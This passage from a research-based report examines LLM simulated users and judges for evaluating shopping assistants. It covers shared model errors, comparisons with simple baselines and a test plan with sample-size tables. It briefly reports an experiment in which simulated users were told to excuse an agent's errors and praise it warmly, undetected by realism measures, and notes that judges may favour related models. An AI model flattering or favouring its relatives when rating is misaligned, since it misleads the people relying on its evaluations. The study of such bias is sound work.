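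Collecting real people's profiles can also cost more than it saves. Sun and colleagues' participants spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire for their twins. At the same rate of pay, 2,000 such questionnaires would cost about as much as 800 complete sessions with people. Those 800 people would give a standard error of about 0.03, whereas 2,000 twins and 50 people would give 0.099 even if the twins' ratings correlated with people's at 0.65. A company that already has customer profiles avoids this cost but still needs ratings from some people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which discusses the use of these models in economics research, also concludes that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

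### Agreement between models

Agreement among several models can replace a human sample only if the models make different mistakes. If six models all estimate that 80% of customers are satisfied when the true figure is 60%, they agree but are all 20 points too high.

In Zerhoudi's study, errors shared by all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in the models' errors. Disagreement between the models was therefore only moderately useful for identifying wrong single-country estimates. When comparing a clearly wrong estimate with an acceptable one, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 71% of the time, whereas guessing would identify it 50% of the time.

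Disagreement among the models was a better guide for differences between two countries, at 87%. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled in these comparisons, just as a constant error cancels when two designs are compared. But many of the estimates were still wrong, meaning clearly more than ten percentage points off. After Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share of wrong estimates among those the data could settle fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%. These were opinion surveys, and Zerhoudi says that anyone applying the idea to interactive products must first test whether the shared error is the same for each product.

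A high realism score isn't enough either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately introduced ten kinds of flaw into simulated users and tested whether four existing sets of realism measures detected them. In one condition, they told the simulated user to excuse a particular agent's errors and praise it more warmly. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four sets detected it. Some overall realism scores were even higher for simulated users told to approve broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten flaws, but this is weaker evidence because they designed both the flaws and the measures.

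A model can also be good at rating satisfaction but poor at playing the customer. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, Claude 3 Haiku's ratings were the closest to people's. But when it played the customer, its communication style scored only 22 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 47 for GPT-5.1. A team that uses one model for both roles has to check each role separately.

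### Comparison with a simple baseline

A model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a much simpler method. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as particular people, based on details such as age, education and politics. They compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar details.

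On American social attitudes, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model matched it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table predicted 39% correctly, and the models did 11 to 22 percentage points worse. The models reproduced the overall spread of answers much better, especially when the researchers asked for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice.

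The errors could mislead a company that wants to know which customers to target. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% to 72% of cases. A store could conclude that older customers dislike its assistant when age makes little difference.

The researchers built the lookup table from thousands of real answers to the same questions, which a team with a new product won't have. But a team with even a small calibration sample can run a similar test. It can set aside half of the human ratings and compare three ways of predicting them: the average of the other half, a simple formula based on facts such as whether the customer bought something and how many messages they sent, and the judge model. The coding-agent study showed that a constant guess can be hard to beat when most customers are happy.

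If the simple formula predicts ratings as well as the judge, the team can use the formula instead, since prediction-powered inference works with any predictor. This may happen more often than companies expect. In Lyu and Thompson's study, a basic statistical model that used only the words in each response picked the one a worker preferred 64.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the best of the judges that rated nearly all the responses. The word-based model was trained on 36,649 human ratings, though, so it was also expensive to build.

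### A test plan

Suppose the store is deciding whether to replace assistant A with assistant B, which runs on another developer's model.

1. The store decides in advance how large a difference would justify switching. It asks customers about the outcome and the experience separately, and corrects and reports the two separately, because the model's error may differ between them.
2. It assigns customers to A or B at random, and invites a random sample of each group to rate their own session.
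3. It chooses judge models from at least two families, including one related to each assistant, and removes the names of models and developers from the logs. This doesn't hide an assistant's writing style, so the store also checks whether each judge favours its relative more than customers do. Having judges grade one dimension at a time may help, though the evidence for that is limited.
4. It uses a separate set of human ratings to pick the judge and prompt, and to compare them with the simple baselines. After that, it changes neither.
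5. It corrects each assistant's ratings using that assistant's own customers. It then reports the raw and corrected averages, the number of human ratings, their correlation with the judge's, and a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Staff read some of the sessions on which the judges disagree most. These are useful for finding problems, but they must stay out of the calibration sample, because the store didn't choose them at random.

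The number of customers the store needs in the second step depends on the decision it is making. The table shows roughly how many customer ratings per assistant would give the store an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if the judge rates 2,000 sessions per assistant and ratings vary as much as in the Rufus study.

| True difference | Customers only | With a judge at *r* = 0.65 | With a judge at *r* = 0.2, best weight |
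|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 325 | 200 | 315 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 1,035 | 1,280 |

If the change is cheap and easy to undo, such as a new greeting, the store may only need to rule out a large drop in satisfaction, and a few dozen ratings per version are enough. If an expensive switch is worthwhile only with a 0.2-point gain, the store needs a few hundred ratings per assistant, even with a good judge. For a difference of 0.1, having the judge rate many more sessions would reduce the number of ratings needed only from 1,035 to about 750. A store that can't collect that many should treat the two assistants as tied on satisfaction and choose on price or task success.
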